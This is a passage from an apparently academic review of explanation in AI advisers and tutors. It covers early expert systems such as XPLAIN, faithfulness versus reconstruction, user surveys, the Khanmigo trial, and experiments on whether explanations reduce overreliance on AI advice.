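Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that writes the adviser and records the reasons for what it writes. He gave XPLAIN causal facts about the heart and general principles about treatment. One principle was that if a finding can cause a dangerous condition that the drug can also cause, the adviser should check for that finding and lower the dose if the patient has it. XPLAIN starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate poisoning. It then searches its causal facts for findings that fit the principle. High calcium and low potassium both fit because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening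 heart rhythm. XPLAIN writes instructions to check for each finding and stores the goal, the principle and the matching facts with them.

If a doctor asks why the adviser needs the potassium level, XPLAIN turns this record into English. The reply gives the goal, the chain of causes from low potassium to fibrillation, the fact that digitalis acts on the heart in the same way, and the resulting rule about the dose. If the doctor then asks about calcium, the reply is shorter and refers back to potassium. XPLAIN leaves out steps that Swartout marked as record-keeping.

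The 1979 trials came before XPLAIN and only collected questions. Swartout argues that the new explanations are better by comparing them with the old ones. The comparison is convincing because the new explanations contain reasons that the old program did not store, but it can't show that doctors notice more bad advice with XPLAIN. The method also guarantees only that the explanation matches the adviser's design. If a causal fact is wrong, the dose and its justification will both be wrong, though a doctor who reads the justification might spot the mistake.

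### Planning an explanation from a goal

XPLAIN's successor, the Explainable Expert Systems framework, was a set of tools for building advisers in many fields. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) list nine requirements drawn from their work on the framework and from studies of how people explain things.

| Requirement | What the explaining part of the system should do |
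|---|---|
| Fidelity | Produce its text from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems |
| Knowledge from multiple sources | Draw on definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and a record of the session |
| Naturalness | Organise each explanation, and the whole dialogue, as people would |
| Responsiveness | Answer follow-up questions, and offer another explanation if the first one fails |
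| Flexibility | Have several ways to answer the same question |
| Sensitivity | Take into account the user's knowledge and goals, the problem and the earlier conversation |
| Extensibility | Let builders add new types of question and new ways to answer |
| Portability | Work in different fields, with room for methods specific to one of them |
| Adaptive capabilities | Learn from experience with users |

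Several of these requirements correspond to MYCIN's faults. MYCIN had fidelity, but it lacked sources of knowledge beyond its rules and had little sensitivity to the earlier conversation. The responsiveness requirement is based on recorded conversations, in which people seeking advice often didn't understand the first explanation and asked follow-up questions. Moore and Paris report no test with users, so the list doesn't show which requirements matter most.

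Their example is an adviser that suggests improvements to Lisp programs. Lisp has two commands, SETQ and SETF, that both assign values. The adviser wants the user to replace SETQ with SETF in a line that gives X the value 1, and it plans its explanation as follows:

1. It starts with the goal that the user should decide to make the change. It splits this into recommending the change and persuading the user.
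2. To persuade the user, it looks for a goal that they share. It chooses making the program easier to maintain.
3. It then decides to contrast the two commands. They differ in many ways, but the adviser picks the difference that bears on maintenance, which is that SETF has more general uses.
4. It plans to tell the user that SETQ works only on simple variables, whereas SETF works on any "generalized variable".
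5. Its record of what the user knows doesn't include generalized variables, so it adds a definition: a storage location that any access function can name.

The resulting text is a four-sentence contrastive explanation that leaves out the differences that don't matter here, as Miller recommends. But it never mentions maintenance, so the user has to guess why a more general command is better. And someone who doesn't know what a generalized variable is may not know what an access function is either.

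The system can recover from such failures because it stores the whole plan, including its assumptions about the user and the alternatives it didn't choose. If the user asks a follow-up question, the system can identify which part of the explanation the question concerns and try another approach, whereas MYCIN could only repeat its rule or move to another one.

Builders also used the framework for advisers on space station faults, computer network faults and treatment in cardiac intensive care. Moore and Paris reused many of their explanation strategies in these fields. This is good, direct evidence that the strategies are portable, but it doesn't show that users in any of the fields understood the explanations.

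Moore also studied human explanation directly. For *What Makes Human Explanations Effective?*, she replaced the language component of an existing tutoring system with a human tutor, recorded the tutor's conversations with students, and compared the tutor's responses with those the system would have produced. This is a good way to find out what the system lacked, because both kinds of explanation are for the same students and problems. But not all of a human tutor's habits are helpful. To find out which ones help students learn, researchers would have to build them into the system and then test the students without assistance.

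### Should an explanation follow the reasoning?

Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that an explanation need not follow the system's own reasoning. In their approach, reconstructive explanation, the expert system first reaches its conclusion. A separate process, with its own store of knowledge, then builds a causal chain from the facts of the case to that conclusion. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) contrasts this with the Explainable Expert Systems framework, which draws its explanations and its advice from the same knowledge.

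The best argument for reconstruction is that the steps that suit a computer may not suit a reader. A mathematician who finds a proof after many failed attempts publishes only the proof. Barzilay and colleagues' own system, which advises software engineers on security, is another example. To reason about a defence that prevents some kind of damage, it has to track five things, including the locations where the defence works and the kinds of damage that would disable it. Its explanation of the same relation includes only the defence and the damage. Reconstruction also works with an existing system, whereas the framework requires builders to write down much more knowledge than the system needs to give advice. Barzilay and colleagues report that builders had been slow to accept this extra work.

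The best argument for fidelity is that a reconstructed explanation can hide a fault. Suppose a digitalis adviser has no rule about potassium, and a typing error makes it lower the dose for low calcium instead of high calcium. It would lower the dose for a patient with low calcium and low potassium. A faithful trace would show the calcium rule, and the doctor could see that it is wrong. A reconstructive explainer with correct medical knowledge would instead cite the low potassium, which is a sound reason for the lower dose. The advice is right for this patient, but the error would stay hidden, and the next patient with low calcium alone would get too little of the drug.

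Whether an explanation must match the system's reasoning depends on what the explanation is for. A doctor deciding about one patient can use a sound argument whatever its origin, as Fok and Weld hold. Anyone who has to repair the adviser, or decide whether to trust it with the next hundred patients, needs to know what it actually did. A reconstructed explanation is acceptable for the doctor's purpose as long as it isn't presented as a record of the system's reasoning.

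Barzilay and colleagues object that reconstruction also duplicates work, since the explainer has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. As a compromise, they propose that a second specialist design a separate description of the field for explanations, which the expert system fills in as it reasons. This takes the burden off the expert who writes the rules, but someone still has to make sure the two descriptions agree.

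### Agents that answer from a model of themselves

A language model has no readable rules that a program could translate into English, so its reports about itself have to be tested separately. Researchers at Georgia Tech avoid part of this problem by writing a description of how an agent works and using a language model only to find the relevant part and put it into words. *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* (Goel, Sikka and colleagues, 2022) defines the three parts of this description by the questions they answer: tasks, the agent's goals, answer "why"; methods, its internal processes, answer "how"; and knowledge, the information it works with, answers "what".

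VERA, the ecology program that Sushri and colleagues equipped in this way, lets students model an ecosystem and run simulations of it. Its main task, finishing an ecology experiment, has two parts: editing a model and finishing a simulation. When a student asks how VERA works, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo first classifies the question. A search program then picks the four parts of the description most similar to the question, and GPT-3.5 Turbo writes an answer from them.

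In the researchers' example, a user asks how best to use VERA's output. The four parts with the highest similarity scores are the explanation module, the ecology model, the "what if" experiment and the user. Their scores are all between 63% and 65%, so the search seems to have barely distinguished between them. The final answer is accurate but general. It advises the user to analyse the results and try different starting conditions.

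VERA's explicit tasks resemble NEOMYCIN's, but NEOMYCIN's tasks ran the program, while VERA's developers wrote its description by hand from the software documentation. They can therefore change the program without updating the description. This is Swartout's objection to canned text, and VERA doesn't meet Moore and Paris's definition of fidelity.

To test VERA, its developer adapted 66 questions from earlier collections and rated each answer high, medium or low for completeness, relevance and accuracy. Another researcher checked some of the ratings, but no students took part. Of the 198 ratings, 197 were high and one was medium. Sushri and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be biased because the developer knew the system well and had chosen the wording of the questions.

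One of the questions was "Why did my simulation give this particular output?" A full answer depends on which simulation the student ran. But Sushri and colleagues describe all 66 questions as independent of context, and the explanation module received only the question and a general description of VERA. So the high rating for this answer can only mean that it correctly described how simulations produce output in general.

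SAMI, the program that suggests contacts to online students, had the same limitation until 2025. It could explain what kind of data it used, but not why it had matched a student with a particular person. In *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Preston de Miranda, Islam and colleagues describe a version that can explain individual matches. SAMI stores facts from students' posts, such as hobbies and time zones, in a database that its matching program also uses. When a student asks about a match, SAMI replaces any names with placeholders, and the language model GPT-4o mini identifies what the question is about. SAMI then retrieves the relevant facts, such as interests the two students share, and the language model writes the reply.

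The researchers tested this version on 25 questions, 18 adapted from an existing collection and 7 new. The database contained posts by members of the research team. All 25 answers were true and included every element the question called for. The researchers had not yet tried it in a class.

Even a correct and complete answer of this kind may not be faithful. Suppose two students both like reading and live in the same time zone, and the time zone decided the match. An answer that lists both facts is true, but it doesn't show which one mattered. The researchers also want SAMI to answer questions such as whether a student would have got a different match if she had mentioned reading. To answer reliably, SAMI would have to rerun the matching program with the new interest, but the method they describe only retrieves facts. Even a better language model couldn't report which fact decided the match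 unless the system gave it a record of the decision.

### A tutor-building agent that shows its formula

Explanations can also help the person who builds a tutor. *AI2T* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024) describes an agent that learns to tutor arithmetic from a teacher, without the teacher having to write code. The teacher solves a problem step by step on the screen. For each step, the agent searches for a formula that produces the number the teacher entered. It then tries new problems, and the teacher marks its steps right or wrong. The finished program can check every step of a student's work and give a stuck student the next step.

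Many formulas can produce the same number. If the teacher adds 7 and 5 in a column and writes 2, the agent should infer that it must add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum, but 7 − 5 is also 2. The agent sometimes finds thousands of candidate formulas. It lists them in a menu and highlights the numbers each one uses, and the teacher can narrow the list by clicking on the numbers the formula should use or describing the formula in words. This explanation is faithful by design because the formula the teacher picks becomes part of the program. The agent hides only technical details, such as converting text into numbers.

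The formula doesn't show when a step applies, for example when to carry a 1. According to Weitekamp and colleagues, similar agents usually learn the formula from one or two examples but need more to learn the conditions for using it. For these conditions, the teacher sees only a score for how certain the agent is that the step is right. In simulations, steps with a score of 100% were correct 99.8% of the time in column addition and always in fractions. Lower scores deserve more caution, because a screenshot in the paper shows two wrong steps with scores of 97%.

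Weitekamp and colleagues ran two studies, each with ten people, nearly all graduate students, who built tutors for column addition and fractions. Participants trained the agent for each tutor until they believed it was entirely correct, and the researchers then tested it on 100 new problems. In the first study, which used a simplified addition task, three of the ten addition tutors and two of the eight fraction tutors were entirely correct. The researchers improved both the agent's learning and the screen for the second study, in which eight of the ten addition tutors and five of the ten fraction tutors were entirely correct, after a median of 22 minutes of training each. The two studies differed in several ways and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random, so the comparison can't show how much any one change helped.

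Five people in the second study noticed the certainty scores, and four used them to decide when to stop training. Three of those four built two entirely correct tutors, compared with two of the other six. Weitekamp and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are useful, but the groups are tiny, and people who notice the scores may be more careful anyway. Neither study compared people who could see the formulas with people who couldn't. At least five people in the second study thought a tutor was finished when it still made mistakes, and the researchers did not test any of the tutors with pupils.

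## What people say they want explained, and what they use

People say they want explanations more often than they ask for them. MYCIN's developers expected doctors to insist on explanations, but surveys at the time had asked doctors only about computers in general. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians what an advisory program should be able to do. Since then, researchers have also interviewed users and students, had people rate explanations, and counted how often students ask a tutor for help.

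### What doctors demanded

Each physician rated 15 demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The demand that a system be able to explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions had the highest average, 1.42, and its ratings varied the least. Portability came second at 1.14. The demand that a system never make an incorrect diagnosis had the second-lowest average, −0.45.

The questionnaire can't show that doctors prefer explanation to accuracy, although the answers look that way. Both items about accuracy set the standard at perfection, which doctors don't expect from human consultants either. No item was about whether a system should be right as often as a specialist. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate it is, but they didn't have physicians choose between explanation and accuracy. A doctor might well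 choose a program that is right 95% of the time and explains nothing over one that explains its advice and is right 80% of the time.

The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a group of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors, of whom 41% replied. Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they can't generalise with certainty to the whole country, but later write that there is no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly. It is safer to rely on the footnote, although the demands did vary little within the sample. Doctors in private practice were more pessimistic than academics about how computers would affect medicine, but the two groups wanted much the same things from computers.

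Nearly half of the physicians had no experience with computers, so they were rating a system they had to imagine. Half of those who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average rating across all the demands had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, although they still ranked the demands in the same order. The course was taught by researchers who built such systems, and hearing what the programs might do seems to have made the physicians ask for more.

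Teach and Shortliffe advised builders to make systems justify their advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms. A plausible explanation could meet that standard even if it weren't faithful to the system's reasoning.

People who had used an assistant also asked for explanations. CALO was an experimental office assistant that learned its user's habits and helped with tasks such as scheduling meetings. Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton interviewed its test users for *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (2008). The users' concerns included where CALO's information came from and how they could check its results. The researchers concluded that explanations could address most of the concerns about trust. Although these users knew the system, interviews can only show what people think would help.

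### Different purposes, different qualities

"Explain your decisions" can mean many things, so Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate 12 qualities of an explanation (*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, 2022). They surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets. The workers imagined using a program that advises on personal investments. Each expert considered one of five programs, including tools for medical diagnosis and hiring. Everyone rated every quality from 1 to 5 for each of several purposes.

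Two of the purposes, making a decision with the program's help and learning about the field from it, roughly match the roles of assistant and tutor. The table gives the average ratings for six of the qualities, with both groups combined.

| Quality of the explanation | For making a decision | For learning about the field |
|---|---|---|
| Shows how certain the system is | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Is truthful about how the system reached its advice | 4.22 | 4.24 |
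| Is easy to understand | 4.07 | 4.19 |
| Helps the person decide what to do next | 3.97 | 3.55 |
| Stays consistent across similar cases | 3.88 | 4.27 |
| Covers everything the system uses, or applies to many cases | 3.34 | 4.04 |

The biggest difference is in the last row. Someone deciding on one investment needs the reasons for that case, while someone who wants to understand investing needs reasons that apply to future cases. The theories of explanation also predict that a learner needs more than a decision-maker.

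The row on truthfulness is harder to reconcile with Agarwal and colleagues, who argued that doctors need faithful explanations and students need plausible ones, because these raters wanted faithfulness equally for both purposes. But the "learner" in this survey is studying a field through a program's findings, so he learns something false if the explanation misreports them. A child learning percentages doesn't depend on the program's reasoning in that way.

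For decisions, the experts ranked interactivity, meaning that the explanation can answer follow-up questions, first among the 12 qualities, while the crowd workers ranked it seventh. Across all purposes, the crowd workers gave more weight than the experts did to explanations tailored to their needs (3.88 against 3.14). Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a system that offers the right explanation to one that waits for questions. If so, a chatbot that answers any question will still disappoint people who would rather not have to ask. This is weak evidence, though, because there were so few raters and none of them used a real system.

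### What students wanted to know about hints

*Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Putnam and Conati, 2019) reports on nine university students who had a button for asking about a tutoring program's hints. The program teaches an algorithm for solving problems in which every variable must be given a value without breaking any rules. It chooses hints by comparing a student's clicks with patterns from 110 earlier users, whom the researchers had sorted into groups that learned more and groups that learned less. For example, frequently resetting the problem was typical of the group that learned less. A student who does this may get a hint to try something else, but the screen doesn't show that the hint is based on other people's clicks.

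The button opened a form rather than showing an explanation. The form had the "why" and "how" options and also let the student ask for some other explanation or for none. One student received no hints, which left eight to analyse. They received 8.5 hints each on average and filled in the form for about half of them, choosing "no explanation" less than 20% of the time. In a questionnaire afterwards, the average rating was 4.4 out of 5 for wanting to know why and 3.9 for wanting to know how.

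But three of the eight students said they had met no situation in which they needed an explanation. Students asked for "why" explanations mostly in the first half of the session, and chose "no explanation" more often as it went on. The researchers had also told everyone to look at the feature at least once, and had recruited from a course on artificial intelligence, whose students are probably more curious than most about how a program works. Only five of the eight could explain the difference between "why" and "how", so the gap between 4.4 and 3.9 means little.

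The students' reasons are more informative than their scores. Some were curious, and others disagreed with a hint. One pointed out that a fast learner told to slow down could read the reasoning, see that it doesn't apply to him and ignore the hint. In such cases, students need an explanation that faithfully describes why the tutor gave the hint. These cases are occasional, which would explain why students can rate explanations highly and still decline most of them.

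### What the law demands

EU law also requires organisations that use automated systems to provide explanations. Case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court interpreted EU data protection law as requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand and use to contest the decision. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result might. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and intelligible, and the Court's example is close to a contrastive explanation.

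Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right when an organisation bases a decision that seriously affects them on a high-risk AI system, such as one that judges creditworthiness or evaluates students. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right might cover a failed examination but is very unlikely to cover a hint about percentages. These rules protect people's ability to challenge a decision, which is a good reason to require explanations even if they don't improve anyone's judgement or learning.

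### Which reasoning traces people like

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate four kinds of text, with 25 people for each kind. Each person saw five questions about the timing of events, each with its answer and a text that led to it. The first kind was the raw reasoning trace of DeepSeek's R1 model. The second was a summary of that trace in under 100 words, and the third was a post-hoc explanation of it, both written by another language model, GPT-4o mini. The fourth came from a simple program that picked out the relevant facts from the passage, so it was always correct.

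On a five-point scale, the raw traces averaged about 3.4 for qualities such as being easy to follow, while the other three kinds scored between 4.2 and 4.9 on every question. People also found the raw traces far more mentally demanding to read, rating them 4.65 for mental demand and the others less than 3.

Bhambri and colleagues then trained four small language models on the same kinds of text and tested them on new questions. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on the raw traces. The program's texts, which readers had liked best, were among the least effective for training. Traces that work well for training can therefore be poor explanations for people, and the researchers recommend writing separate ones for users.

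The ratings don't show which text was most faithful. For the item called "faithfulness", people rated whether the reasoning agreed with the facts in the passage. They also rated whether the text helped them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, and the program's texts scored highest, at 4.86. But the program had assembled those texts from the passage without a language model, and they didn't describe anyone's reasoning. People felt that they understood the model because the argument was clear and correct. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this when they argued that users' opinions can't establish faithfulness.

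The study also casts some doubt on what people say in surveys. Liao and colleagues' crowd workers put compactness last of the 12 qualities, but the frustration of people who read R1's long traces suggests that people underrate brevity until they have to read something long. The two groups were different people, though, and the traces may have had other faults besides their length.

Some companies already hide raw traces from users. When OpenAI released its model o1 in September 2024, it announced that ChatGPT would show a model-written summary instead of the full trace. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw trace for signs of trouble. Bhambri and colleagues note that OpenAI's later gpt-oss models also produce a summary for users. Judging by the ratings, users will find a summary more pleasant than a raw trace. But the researchers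 kept only traces that led to correct answers, so the raters had no chance to notice a summary that left out a faulty step.

For students, companies have instead changed the form of the help. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that uses questions and hints to lead students through a problem, though students can switch it off. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, had launched a similar tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. Khanmigo provides the best record so far of what students do with such help.

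### A tutor one click away

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The students were below grade level in mathematics and already attended remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available in a chat window. The other grades continued their usual sessions with teachers, worksheets and often other practice software.

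Khanmigo responds with hints and questions instead of answers. Students could click ready-made requests beside each exercise rather than type their own. The schools had removed most of the usual obstacles, since the software was free, a teacher was present and the timetable already included time for it.

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages to their exercises. Almost all the students (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student contacted it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions that included a mistake.

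The messages themselves were mostly short:

- 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, such as "6 x 8".
- 24.2% were clicks on the ready-made requests.
- 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.
- 12.6% showed little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer.
- 9.3% had nothing to do with the exercise. One student asked for an essay on the history of pizza.

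The bare answers don't show how hard students were thinking. A tutor that asks "What are the side lengths?" invites the reply "10, 6", and a student who gives it may be thinking hard. In the ICAP framework's terms, the 14.5% most clearly show constructive work. Silence after a mistake is also ambiguous, because some students may have found the error themselves or asked the teacher, who had only a handful of others to look after.

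In January 2026, Khan Academy changed the software so that the chat window opened automatically, which let Oreopoulos and Low test whether having to click was the obstacle. Neither the share of exercise sessions with a message nor the number of messages in those sessions changed detectably. Students still had to decide that they wanted help and work out what to say. After the trial ended, Khan Academy redesigned the software so that Khanmigo joins in during practice, because students weren't seeking it out. A related experiment gives an early sign that this approach may be better. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found their most encouraging results on a delayed test when AI help was part of the practice routine, although the gains were only marginally significant.

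Students have also made little use of at least one AI tutoring program besides Khanmigo. LA School Report describes a program that students used for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, against a target of two 30-minute sessions.

### What the test scores can and can't show

Students in the Khan Academy grades scored somewhat higher on the district's mathematics test. The estimated gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second. The estimate for both years combined was 0.06 SD per school year.

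These figures include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions and no longer used the program there. Adjusting for them, Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full second year of participation had an effect of 0.14 SD. Khan Academy founder Sal Khan chose this figure to "anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* (2026). This standard adjustment assumes that students got no benefit from the program after they left. If they kept some of the benefit, the true figure is lower.

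These figures measure the effect of the whole program. Students in the Khan Academy grades got Khanmigo along with exercises matched to their test results and about 30 minutes of practice a week on the platform. To judge how much Khanmigo contributed, Oreopoulos and Low compared the gain per hour of practice with an earlier estimate for Khan Academy without AI. Their trial found a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour. The earlier study, by Eames and colleagues, found 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their practice time most efficiently. The trial's result falls between those two values, so practice alone could explain it.

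This comparison can't rule out a small contribution from Khanmigo. Eames and colleagues also found lower returns for weaker students, and the trial had only weaker students, so their gains were higher than expected. Oreopoulos and Low think teacher supervision was the reason. A trial could separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of supervision only if it included a group with the same exercises and supervision but no Khanmigo.

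### Why demand and use don't measure benefit

Counting who opens an explanation is cheap, and it is tempting to compare those who open it with those who don't. The comparison can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose a class has 50 weak students, who would score 50 points on a test, and 50 strong ones, who would score 80. An explanation adds 5 points to the score of anyone who reads it. If 40 of the weak students and 10 of the strong ones open it, the readers average

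(40 × 55 + 10 × 85) / 50 = 61,

while the others average

(10 × 50 + 40 × 80) / 50 = 74.

The explanation raised every reader's score by 5 points, yet readers average 13 points lower than non-readers because most of them were weak students to begin with. If strong students are keener to read it, and 40 of them do so along with 10 weak students, readers average 79 and non-readers 56, so the 5-point benefit looks like 23 points. Researchers can avoid both errors by deciding at random who gets the explanation.

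A low count doesn't prove that an explanation is useless either. The students who would gain most may not know that they need it. A student with the illusion of explanatory depth that Rozenblit and Keil described has no reason to click on "Why?". Another student may know that she is confused but be unable to say what confuses her. Oreopoulos and Low cite Khan Academy's leaders as saying that students often struggled to formulate the questions a conversational tutor requires.

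Companies that run AI tutors can experiment on a scale that academic researchers rarely reach. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, describe how Khan Academy does this with Khanmigo. They measure tutoring quality and student engagement, and test changes to the model, its instructions and its personalisation. Such experiments can show that a change made students write to the tutor more often, but finding out whether those students learned more requires a test they take without the tutor.

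Students who use learning software more don't always learn more. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study by Robinson and colleagues in which human tutors encouraged children in American elementary schools to use reading software. The children used it more, but their achievement didn't rise. Students may not benefit from explanations even if they read every one. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) found in *Turning Errors into Successes* that adults who received explanations of their mistakes did not reliably outscore those who saw only the correct answer.

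## Experiments with assistants: do explanations help people judge advice?

Controlled experiments avoid the main weakness of usage records because researchers randomly assign who gets an explanation. Participants usually make a series of decisions with a system's advice, and some also see an explanation of each piece of advice. The researchers make sure that some of the advice is wrong and don't say which. They then compare how often each group accepts the right advice and how often it accepts the wrong advice.

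### Two ways to raise a score

Suppose each decision is a choice between two options, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The system is right 75% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 70% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. The share of decisions they get right is

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.625.

An explanation might make people more willing to accept any advice. If they then accept 80% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, their score rises to 0.675. A different explanation might help them tell right advice from wrong. If they then accept 75% of the right advice and 55% of the wrong advice, their score is also 0.675.

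The two scores are equal, but only the second group has become better at judging advice. If the system gets worse and is right only half the time, the first group scores 0.55, the same as people without explanations, while the second group scores 0.60. If a system is right in a share *a* of cases and people accept a share *x* more of both right and wrong advice, their score changes by *x*(2*a* − 1), so it rises if the system is right more than half the time and falls if it is right less than half the time.

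A simple measure of judgement is therefore the share of right advice people accept minus the share of wrong advice they accept. In the example, the difference is 10 percentage points without explanations, still 10 in the first group, and 20 in the second.

### What experiments found before chatbots

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people a system that was about as accurate as they were. The tasks included judging whether reviews were positive and answering questions from a law-school admission test. People working with the system did better than people or the system alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

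In the same year, Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting which type of forest covers a piece of land. People felt they knew more about reoffending. On the forest task, many of the explanations neither improved people's understanding of the system nor helped them see when to trust it. Learning that the soil type influenced a prediction is little use to someone who doesn't know which trees grow in which soil. On the reoffending task, the most useful explanation showed how much each factor had raised or lowered the prediction. Explanations of what would have changed the prediction, which are close to the contrastive explanations that Miller recommends, didn't seem to bring people's trust closer to the system's accuracy.

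Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested changes to how people received advice rather than to the explanations. Their 199 participants chose substitute ingredients for meals with a system's help. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These measures reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the measures mainly helped people who said they enjoyed thinking hard. A company that chose its design by user ratings would probably reject the one that best prevents overreliance.

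### When is checking worth the trouble?

People may accept bad advice because checking it costs more than they expect to gain. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They compare the costs and benefits of engaging with a task against those of relying on the system. In a simple version of this comparison, a person checks the advice if

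*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is how likely he thinks it is that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss he would suffer from an error, and *c* is the time and effort the check would take.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system tells a person which exit of a maze he can reach. He thinks the system is wrong one time in five, a mistake would cost him $2, and a check always reveals a mistake. The check is worth 0.2 × 1 × $2 = 40 cents to him. In a large maze, finding the route himself might take a dollar's worth of effort, so he accepts the answer unchecked. If the system draws the route and following it takes 10 cents' worth of effort, he checks. In a small maze that he could solve with 10 cents' worth of effort, he checks with or without the drawing.

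Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes in five studies of 731 people. They varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake, and all three affected overreliance. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier. This agrees with Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps if it lets people verify the answer.

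The inequality also suggests why other explanations fail. A list of the factors behind a prediction of reoffending can't show whether the prediction will come true, so *d* is close to zero. An explanation can also lower *p* as well as *c*. If a fluent argument convinces the person in the maze that the system is wrong only one time in 25, the check is worth 0.04 × $2 = 8 cents to him, and he no longer spends 10 cents on it. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test this effect in their maze experiments, but it would account for explanations that make people accept more wrong advice.

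*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 such experiments. On average, people working with a system did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if a system is 90% accurate and a person 80%, they might reach 87% together. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and explanations made no significant difference. This average covers many kinds of explanation, so it could hide a benefit from the few that make advice easy to check. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of the research on chatbots.

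### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A chatbot usually gives an answer and then supports it with facts or steps. Most of these supporting texts are subject explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The last column of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

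| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only an answer accepted more of the wrong answers than of the right ones, probably because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. On these questions, the wrong answer often sounded more likely. The experiment therefore shows what happens when intuition misleads people, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for easier questions.

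Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by nearly 5. Readers rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost equally on how well the response justified its answer, with averages of 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Explanations also made readers less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. About two-thirds wanted to after an answer alone, compared with 28% after an explained one.

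Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Those visits could account for the whole drop. If 28% of people open a link, and 78% of them would otherwise have accepted the wrong answer, slightly under half of that 78% would have to change their minds. Kim and colleagues found that the linked pages were real and tended to be accurate even when the answer was wrong, so a reader could discover the conflict. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because it disagreed with its sources.

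Other people wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Links to invented pages, or to pages that repeated the answer's mistake, would mislead these readers. The benefit of sources in this experiment therefore depends on good sources, which chatbots don't always supply.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One began by saying that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is slightly less than half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. A contradiction is easy to check because the reader needs only the text on the screen. But contradictions occurred in the explanations for only three of the twelve questions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random,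 so those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

### Evidence in the same window

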